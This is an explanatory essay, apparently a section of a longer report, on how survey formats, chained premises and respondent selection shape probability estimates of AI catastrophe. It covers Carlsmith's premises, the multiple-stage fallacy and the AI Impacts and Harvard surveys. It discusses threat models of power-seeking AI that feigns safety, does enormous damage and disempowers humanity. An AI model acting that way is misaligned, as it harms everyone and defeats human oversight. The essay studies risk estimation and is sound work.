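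Researchers can test which formats produce the most accurate answers by asking about rare events whose frequencies are known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment of this kind for the institute in 2024. Some formats were doing better than others among the few hundred participants so far, but Karger didn't know whether that would hold up. A reader's comment, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, proposed using such results to recompute the XPT's estimates without the forecasters who handle small probabilities badly, or with less weight on them.

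### What each format loses

The table shows how common types of form record four beliefs. The bands in this example are under 1%, 1–10%, 10–50%, 50–90% and over 90%.

| Format | 1 in a million | 1 in 200 | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free percentage | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 95% | 99% |
| Whole-number slider | 0 | 0 or 1 | 95 | 99 |
| Bands | Under 1% | Under 1% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Odds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1.05 | 1 in 1.01 |
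| Minus the logarithm of the probability | 6.0 | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Logarithm of the odds | −6.0 | −2.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

If people can enter any percentage, they can in principle express any probability. But they tend to give round numbers between 1 and 99, and few will pay attention to the number of zeros in an answer like 0.0001%.

**Sliders** are quicker, but one that stops only at whole numbers can't record an answer between 0 and 1%. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, used such a slider to ask hillwalkers, climbers and skiers how likely a person crossing a steep slope is to set off an avalanche. They randomly assigned people to answer as a percentage, as a number of slopes out of 100, or as a number of days out of 100. The format made a significant difference only at the two lowest of the five danger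 levels, so the trouble again seems to be with small probabilities. The slider also started at 0, and Ebert and colleagues discarded one answer of 0 for a higher danger level because the respondent seemed not to have moved the slider. An unmoved slider would be much harder to spot on a question about extinction, where 0 is a plausible answer.

A printed line has similar faults. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who had to mark their probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt uncomfortable because the line gave them so little guidance, and when they put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them out to look neat. Small probabilities are also hard to mark, since 1 in 200 is only half a millimetre from the zero on a 10-centimetre line.

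**Bands** are easy to fill in and don't imply false precision, but the outer ones are too coarse. The alignment optimist answered "under 1%" to three of the Snapshot's statements, which could mean 1 in 200 or 1 in a million. A probability of 1 in 200 would justify a large research programme, while 1 in a million perhaps wouldn't. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, found that forecasters do better with scales that allow finer distinctions, so bands probably lose information in the middle as well. Adding bands for 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on would distinguish between small probabilities. But judging by the clinicians, the extra bands would themselves lower people's answers, so any choice of bands affects the results.

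Odds work well for rare events but badly for likely ones, since hardly anyone thinks of 95% as "1 in 1.05". They can also be hard to picture. The medical experts in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* found it almost impossible to imagine a hundred patients with a rare cancer and a particular set of characteristics. It is presumably no easier to imagine fifteen million Earths, with humans going extinct on one of them.

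A **logarithmic scale** gives every factor of ten the same amount of space. *The Improbability Scale* defines one as

$$IS = -\log_{10}(p),$$

where $p$ is the probability. A major failure on the next Space Shuttle launch scores 2.3, based on experience at the time, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. An "under 1%" band would put these two together although one is more than 600,000 times as likely as the other. The two medians from the institute's surveys, 5% and 1 in 15 million, score 1.3 and 7.2.

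A scale of $\log_{10}(p)$ squeezes high probabilities together, putting both 95% and 99% close to 0. That's a serious problem for a question like P(doom), on which some people answer above 95%. The logarithm of the odds, $\log_{10}(p/(1-p))$, spreads out both ends, with 1% at about −2 and 99% at about 2. Its main drawback is that most people have never seen such a scale, so the form would have to print ordinary probabilities next to the marks, and the organizers would have to choose which ones.

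### When 50% means "no idea"

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) concluded in *Fifty-fifty=50%?* that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the everyday sense of having no idea, rather than as a probability. In surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many people had answered exactly 50. Their two studies found this excess when people filled in an empty box, but not when the form showed explicit response options.

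This can badly distort an average. Suppose 80 people think an event has a 2% chance, and another 20 have no idea and write 50. The mean is

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 11.6\%,$$

though everyone with an opinion said 2%. The median stays at 2%. For an event that most people consider nearly certain, the same habit drags the mean down instead. *What can we learn from the fifties?* makes the general point that treating every 50 as an ordinary answer biases group statistics. But deleting them all would be wrong too, because some people really do mean 50%.

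A form can reduce the excess of 50% answers by explaining what 50% means. Before asking how likely AI was to have subjective experience by certain years, Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that 50% means that something is "equally likely as unlikely" to occur. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) recommend a printed scale from 0 to 100% and examine how to redistribute the excess 50s afterwards. A separate "no idea" box would be even simpler, and would also help with the Snapshot's statement comparing technical research with policy work.

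### Gut numbers that change from day to day

When Bensinger collected quantitative predictions by leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he called such figures "ass numbers" and warned that they often change from hour to hour and day to day. He thinks a contradiction between two of them means something has gone wrong, but that some contradictions are to be expected. He also thinks it may be a terrible idea to spend too long producing these numbers, because brains don't naturally work in real numbers and spending much time in an unfamiliar format could skew a person's reasoning.

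He defends them anyway as a tool to use sometimes, because they make communication crisper and give people practice at calibration, so that they have decent numbers when they need them. This seems right as long as readers know how much a number varies. Christiano's swings between 33% and 66% amount to halving or doubling the odds around 50%. If somebody's 1% varies by the same factor, it will range from about 0.5% to 2%. Readers should therefore ignore the difference between one person's 1% and another's 1.5%. The choice of answer format can apparently turn 1% into 1 in a million, a far larger change than this day-to-day variation could produce.

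### Drawing a whole distribution

For timelines, people can give a probability distribution instead of a single number. In an August 2020 thread on LessWrong, participants used Elicit, a tool from the research organization Ought, to spread their probabilities for the arrival of human-level AGI across all future years. Each person assigned probabilities to intervals of years, and Elicit turned them into a curve that others could lay over their own. Fourteen people took part, according to the organizers' account, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*.

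The organizers combined the curves, giving more weight to comments with more votes. The median of the combined curve was 20 June 2047, but its highest point was on 2 November 2033. Both dates describe the same curve. Someone who reported only the most likely date would have seemed to expect AGI 14 years earlier than someone who reported the median. (The exact days come from the software. The organizers shared them mostly out of curiosity, since people had forecast slightly different things.)

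A median also hides the tail. One participant in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020) relied mainly on the rule that things have an even chance of lasting twice as long as they already have. The participant dated AI research from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, 64 years earlier. Extended to other probabilities, the rule puts the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after another $t$ years at

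$$\frac{64}{64+t}.$$

One participant's forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2041, 50% by 2084 and 75% by 2212. Reporting only the median, 2084, would hide the one-in-four chance that AGI has not arrived by 2212. Another participant gave a 52% chance that AGI never arrives, mostly because humanity might go extinct first, so their forecast had no median date. A form asking only for the 50% year would have recorded "never" and left out the roughly one-in-five chance they gave to AGI arriving before 2100.

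Probability curves show differences that a single date would understate. A participant compared the combined forecast with one by the writer Holden Karnofsky, who was predicting "transformative AI" rather than human-level AGI. The medians, 2047 and 2060, are only 13 years apart. But the combined curve put the chance of arrival before 2036 at about 30%, while Karnofsky put it at a little over 10%. That difference matters much more to anyone deciding what to do in the next few years.

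The Elicit tool also distorted some forecasts. The researcher Ethan Perez wanted the later part of his curve to be flat, but Elicit's smoothing made it slope downwards. The curves also had no natural way to show the probability that AGI would never arrive. Tim Dettmers, who works on large language models, thought AGI would need quantum computers and would come around 2035–2037 or not at all. On a friend's advice, he put the rest of his probability after 2100, where it looks the same as a forecast for 2150. He also required that an AGI make no "silly" mistakes, and wrote that with a looser definition he would have been pretty much in line with Perez.

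Because people had attached reasons to their intervals, others could object to a particular part of a forecast. Ben Pace, one of the organizers, first gave 30% to the world reaching a stable state in which nobody could build AGI on their own. A reader called this far too optimistic. Pace agreed and drew a new curve, which gave a combined 15% to that outcome and to civilizational collapse or some other catastrophe halting AI research. He had also noticed that he had put some probability in 2080–2100 when he meant "after 2100", a mistake nobody could have found if he had given only a single date.

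Perez's median also moved, from 2046 to 2040, after the organizers averaged the forecast from his reasoning about current AI methods with the curve of the participant who had used the Dartmouth rule. Perez thought the mixture better represented his beliefs, but worried that it counted some routes to AGI twice, since the other curve arguably included them already. He suggested that everyone show both the curve they had drawn before looking at the others and the one they ended up with, which would have given readers both the independent impressions and the all-things-considered views.

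## Breaking a risk estimate into linked statements

The participants in the Elicit thread split their forecasts by year. People can also split a risk into the steps that lead to it. They estimate how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, then multiply these probabilities to estimate the overall risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021) used six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the probability that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

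His premises are about "APS systems". These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith's premises, slightly shortened, are that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
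2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion in total (65%).
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
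6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each number assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the total is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05.$$

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He put only 40% on the third premise partly because an AI that pretends to be safe would need a fairly specific pattern of motives, and people would be watching for it. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humanity permanently losing control.

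In May 2022 he raised his total to over 10%, without saying which premises had changed. He had probably become more pessimistic about at least one premise other than the first, because faster AI progress can hardly explain the whole increase. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, the product would have risen only to 7.9%.

The total is very sensitive to the inputs. If someone answers 60% to each of six questions and someone else answers 80%, their totals are

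$$0.6^6 \approx 5\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8^6 \approx 26\%.$$

These two people are never more than 20 points apart on any question, so they might think they mostly agree. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

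Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, invited others to review the report and give their own estimates. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, and an anonymous software engineer. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, who first answered alone and then discussed the questions as a team. The table gives their final medians, from May 2023. All numbers are percentages.

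| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. Huge damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | No answer | 2 |
| Engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
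| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, but thinks enormous damage is nearly certain if the first three premises are true. The engineer is confident that the systems will be built, but expects smaller accidents to make people fix the problem in time. If APS systems arrived next year, Wallace's estimate should rise a lot and the engineer's should hardly change.

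The product of Kokotajlo's six answers is about 108 times Garfinkel's. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 5, disempowerment for 3.2, timelines for 2.6, and the other three premises for the rest. Thorstad's total is extremely low mainly because he gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity's disempowerment would be permanent.

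The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians for those premises multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. But their medians for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They mostly seem to think that people would prevent or contain the damage.

The superforecasters also gave only 40% to the sixth premise, which is largely about values, like the Snapshot's statement about an AI-only future. This was one reason Carlsmith didn't move far towards their total. A shared list could leave this premise out and ask for the probability of disempowerment, so that the total doesn't mix a forecast with a moral judgment.

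### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

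Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this example to argue that long chains make almost anything look unlikely. It grants that a low forecast may have been sensible in August. The mistake was to think a candidate who had already won four stages would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage. Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy".

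One part of the objection is that people don't adjust enough for the earlier steps. Suppose someone thinks that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it's hard, each of three steps towards a catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it's easy, each has a 10% chance. Every step has a 50% chance when considered alone, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But the true total is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 36.5\%.$$

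If the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance and the third has an 89% chance. It's difficult to change your mind this much when you are only imagining that the first step has happened.

People also prefer moderate numbers. Six steps at 95% each multiply to 74%, but many people feel overconfident giving even one answer of 95%. A sceptic can also keep adding steps until the product is tiny.

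A catastrophe might happen without all of the listed steps. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith accepts this, calls his total a lower bound, and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. Lifland gave 30% to Carlsmith's scenario but 35–40% to any kind of existential catastrophe through AI. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can make a risk look small by moving some of it into another category, and suggested giving the broader estimate as well.

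Some of the reviewers' answers fit the objection. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall risk of 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the whole scenario was 1%. (Multiplying medians can produce such a gap by itself, so the second case is weaker evidence.)

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5%, but called that figure "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used three steps instead of six, and his answers of 85%, 95% and 95% multiply to 77%. He also thinks survival is the outcome that needs a long list of things to go right. If six things each have an 80% chance of happening, the risk is 26% when catastrophe requires all six, but 74% when survival does.

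Carlsmith tried to check for these effects by rewriting his argument with three premises, and by estimating the probability that each step *won't* happen. He got about 5% every time. But he was deliberately keeping his answers consistent, and had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises, so this is a weak test. Giving the different versions to different people would be more informative.

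### Why an overall guess isn't safer

Carlsmith's main reply is that a single direct estimate can hide the same mistakes. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, someone who estimates its probability directly may overlook several of them. Vivid detail can also push a direct estimate up, as it may have done in the AI Impacts question about losing control. Estimating each step separately at least lets other people see which number looks wrong.

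In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends the chain of estimates he used to find the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky had called it a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman points out that he made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps. He admits that it is hard to imagine those steps vividly enough, and that his first version gave far too much probability to failure for "other" reasons. But he had wanted cryonics to work, so he wasn't a sceptic looking for extra steps.

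Kaufman adds that businesses routinely use such chains to predict what share of people will become customers, and that this works much better than guessing the share directly. However, a business can usually measure how many people complete each step, while nobody can measure how often misaligned AI goes on to disempower humanity. The success of sales forecasts shows that multiplying the steps' probabilities is sound, but it is little evidence that anyone can estimate those probabilities well for AI.

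One compromise is to ask for both the probability of each step and a direct estimate of the total. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether the product of their answers differed from the total they would have given directly, and in which direction. If someone's steps multiply to 5% but their direct estimate is 20%, they can look for a route to the outcome that the steps leave out or a step they gave too low a probability, or they may decide that the direct estimate was too high.

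### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The same dispute came up over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In a review, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five things that could prevent the catastrophe they predict, and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones haven't prevented it.

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Training with human feedback, roughly as companies do it now, is enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment (70%).
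- Researchers find better alignment methods that work (70%).
- People shut AI down after a near miss (60%).
- AI isn't able to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

For a catastrophe to happen, all five have to fail:

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 2.6\%.$$

Bentham's Bulldog considers even this risk insanely high, and wants the world to do much more about it. (He had originally put 30% on the last item, which made the total 2.3%.)

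Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the review makes all of the mistakes in Yudkowsky's description of the fallacy. His best example is the third item, which assumes that ordinary training has already failed. Some of the reasons for optimism given there are that researchers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and train it in many environments, which Harms calls double counting. If the failure of ordinary training reduced the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, the total risk estimate would double to 5.2%.

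Harms also thinks that 60% is far too high for a successful shutdown. The AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the shutdown has only a 33% chance. With both changes, the risk is 8.7%. Harms is relying on a chain of moderate numbers himself, so his argument is open to the same objection, but it shows how many conditions one optimistic item can contain.

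Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge, writing that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier failures and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He also thinks AI differs from Silver's example, because a candidate who had passed the early stages would very probably pass the rest, whereas even a misaligned AI that nobody has shut down might not be able to kill everyone. These are fair points, but Harms's criticism of the third item still seems right, because writing down a condition is much easier than reasoning as though it were true.

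Moderate numbers can also make the risk look large. Harms imagines someone who thinks humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and who gives survival a modest-sounding 99% chance each year. This implies a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

The 2.6% also leaves out misuse. Bentham's Bulldog gives about an 8% chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so most of the AI risk he sees is outside the chain. Harms adds that AI could gradually outcompete humans without attacking them.

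Harms would replace the five items with two, that people might never build superintelligence and that things might be fine if they do. He puts a ban after a warning under the first, because the book argues for exactly such a ban. He also thinks that anyone who gives less than 5% to doom if someone builds superintelligence is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers give 2.9% in that case. But if nobody would shut AI down after a near miss, the same numbers give

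$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 7.2\%.$$

So part of their disagreement is about whether humanity will stop in time, rather than how dangerous the technology is. Without the list, readers could not have learned this from the 2.6% or Harms's 5% threshold.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

A survey can also link statements by asking about the same outcome under different assumptions, instead of arranging them in one chain. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP used its scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress by 2030 to ask about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

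| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. The median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% if progress is rapid. The institute also divided each expert's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. AI's median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

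To get an overall risk from such answers, a reader also needs the probability of each scenario. Someone who accepts the 2% and 10% for 2100, gives rapid progress a 14% chance and treats everything else as slow should estimate the risk at about 3%. With a 50% chance of rapid progress, the estimate should be 6%. LEAP's earlier figure of 23% can't be used as a scenario's probability because it is a predicted share of votes. The scenarios only describe progress up to 2030. AI progress could be slow until then and speed up in the 2030s, so the 2% isn't the risk if AI stays weak.

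Other forecasts from the same survey are relevant to near misses. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Respondents most often expected errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, so the event needn't involve a power-seeking AI, which Carlsmith's fourth premise requires. Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These forecasts are much easier to check than a 60% chance that people would shut AI down, although restricting one release is a far weaker response than a shutdown.

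### Why the difference doesn't show cause

Worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in more than speed, and those other differences could be what makes them dangerous. So the table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 2100 from 10% to 2%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a reckless race between the US and China. Progress is rapid with a probability of 90% if they race and 10% if they don't, and is otherwise slow. The race makes both countries neglect safety, so the risk of catastrophe is 11% with a race and 1% without one. The speed of progress has no effect of its own. Because 90% of the rapid worlds and 10% of the slow worlds contain a race, the conditional forecasts are

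$$\text{rapid: } 0.9 \times 11\% + 0.1 \times 1\% = 10\%,$$

$$\text{slow: } 0.1 \times 11\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 2\%.$$

These are exactly LEAP's figures for 2100, but in this example slowing AI down without ending the race wouldn't save anyone.

Slowing down could instead reduce the risk by more than the table suggests. That would be the case if progress were rapid mainly in worlds where alignment turns out to be easy, because the ease of alignment would partly hide the danger of speed.

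LEAP's respondents seem to think that speed itself matters. Both optimists and pessimists wrote in their explanations that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But the percentages don't show how much of the difference comes from speed. The institute claims only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

A question about cause has to say why progress is slow. For example:

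> Suppose an earthquake destroys most of the world's advanced chip factories next year, and AI progress is slow through 2030 as a result. What is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100?

An earthquake that destroyed a country's chips would not be evidence about whether governments are reckless or alignment is hard, so respondents have less reason to change their minds about either. The earthquake would have other effects, though, and might well make that country more reckless. Someone who wants to know whether a treaty would help should ask about that directly.

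## Who answers, and what makes them shade their answers

Different groups give very different answers, even to a carefully worded question. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A month later, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a book talk at Harvard University a similar question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The researchers in the AI Impacts survey had given 5% in 2023.

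| Group | Date | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, no deadline | October 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders, before 2100 | February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, no deadline | March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The organizers asked these groups different questions and found their respondents in very different ways, so the results alone don't show that people who know more about AI safety worry more than AI researchers do, or that the public worries most.

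### People at a safety summit

The 59 leaders were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism holds for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. They had also agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine were 70% or higher.

Their question didn't say what causes the catastrophe, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count even if AI had nothing to do with it. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another wouldn't count a future without humans as disempowerment if human preferences still strongly influenced it.

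Still, most of the gap between 25% and 5% probably comes from the choice of people. Someone who thinks that AI is safe has little reason to make a career of AI safety. The forum user titotal pointed out that this also affects timelines, because people who expect AGI to be very far away are less likely to find the work urgent. Half of the leaders put the year in which AGI is 50% likely between 2031 and 2036. Another reader of the results compared this with a chart from the AI Impacts survey, where the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120. (The leaders' milestone was easier, since machines only had to be able to do more than 90% of today's jobs.)

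One critic thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety. The critic objected to inviting people partly because they share certain views, telling them to read memos by the group's most central people, polling them, and then reporting that leaders in the field agree. This objection matters most for the question about where more resources should go, because 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, which several widely read memos had recommended.

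An organizer replied that attendees themselves had voted those memos to the top, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. The organizer didn't have full data on this. Next time, the organizers could send the survey with the invitation and the memos afterwards.

Another critic named five schools of thought on AI safety, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The critic was more concerned about whether the organizers had invited each school's sharpest opponents of the majority view. Readers couldn't tell from a median that these people were missing, because five dissenters hardly move the median of 59 people, however good their arguments.

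### What else changed at Harvard

The Harvard audience had come to hear Nate Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and few people who find that title ridiculous would attend. But Kestin and Soares also changed three other things from the AI Impacts survey.

Respondents at Harvard were told to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This makes the answer a conditional probability, and the condition removes one of the main ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe. For example, ruling out a shutdown after a near miss multiplies the blogger Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of the risk from superintelligence by 2.5. If the condition had the same effect at Harvard, the mean without it would have been about 20%, not far above the AI researchers' 16.2%. The added sentence could therefore explain a lot of the difference, though one blogger's numbers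 are no basis for correcting a survey.

People also chose one of seven bands instead of writing a number. Only two of the bands were below 20%. The middle one, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which is a tempting choice for anyone who has no idea. Many people in the audience were unsure, and the audience's average confidence before the talk was 2.7 on a scale from 1 ("pure guess") to 5.

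Finally, AI had become far more capable in the more than two years since the AI researchers answered, so they might have given higher numbers too if asked again in March 2026.

Another question from the same evening is better evidence that the answers depended on who attended. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, using the exact words of a well-known public statement. Before the talk, 93% agreed. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence in a 2024 survey, as had 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. The wording can't explain the gap of 53 percentage points between the two Harvard groups. Two years of news could explain part of it, but the rest must come mostly from who attended the talk.

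Another group that chose to take part was also more worried than the AI Impacts respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes people who volunteered to forecast AI's scores on various tests. Three quarters of them put the chance of HLMI having "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction, above 10%. The median in the AI Impacts survey was 5%.

### An hour with a persuasive speaker

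Soares spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. After 13 minutes of questions from the audience, people could take the survey again.

The median answer rose one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which makes the effect look larger than it was. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the arguments.

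| Previous familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing at all.) The drop among the experts is the work of two people, so it could easily be chance.

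The newcomers may simply have heard good arguments for the first time. But they had also just spent an hour with the speaker and people who had come to hear him, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have raised the answers, even though the poll was anonymous. The familiarity ratings are also uncertain, because people gave them only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might have called themselves a newcomer because they now realized how little they had known before.

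The talk came from one side of the debate, and a good speaker from the other side would presumably have lowered newcomers' estimates. A newcomer's estimate therefore depends a great deal on who they heard last. The same must be true of people who fill in a Snapshot after reading a book or listening to a podcast, so it would help if they wrote on the sheet the date and what they had recently read or heard.

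### The researchers who didn't answer

The AI Impacts survey avoids the worst of this problem because Grace and colleagues chose whom to invite, emailing every researcher they could find who had published at the six venues. According to AI Impacts, 18,459 of the 20,066 emails went to working addresses, and 2,778 people (15% of those with working addresses) answered at least one question.

If the 15% are more worried than the other 85%, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. Suppose that researchers who give at least 10% to extinction or severe disempowerment were twice as likely to respond as everybody else. They made up 47% of the people who answered the question without a deadline, so their real share would be

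$$\frac{0.47/2}{0.47/2 + 0.53} \approx 31\%.$$

That is a big difference, though nearly a third of the field would still be giving at least 10%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to questions that assume somebody will eventually build HLMI, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

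Dietterich is right that some questions presuppose HLMI, but that doesn't seem to have pushed the answers up. People gave lower answers to the question that told them to assume HLMI than to the extinction questions, which didn't. His refusal to answer is a bigger problem, because if many other sceptics also read the questions and left, their low estimates are missing from every average.

Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have declined because the survey asked about extinction. Those who opened the survey could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Half the respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they reached it.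 The specific questions about extinction came at the end, and 95% of the people who answered anything got that far.

Grace also estimates that about 15% of those who looked at the questions, or roughly 490 people, left without answering any. More than 15,000 others never looked, probably for reasons closer to those of Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't respond when strangers email her asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people who get less email and people who are keen to give their opinions.

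Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction, yet their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the headline number. It's much weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who have thought hard about the subject and reject the premise, because sceptics who didn't take part are missing from this group too.

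The organizers also checked who was less likely to respond. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded somewhat less often, and their median estimates for extinction were higher, so their lower response rate would lower the overall result.

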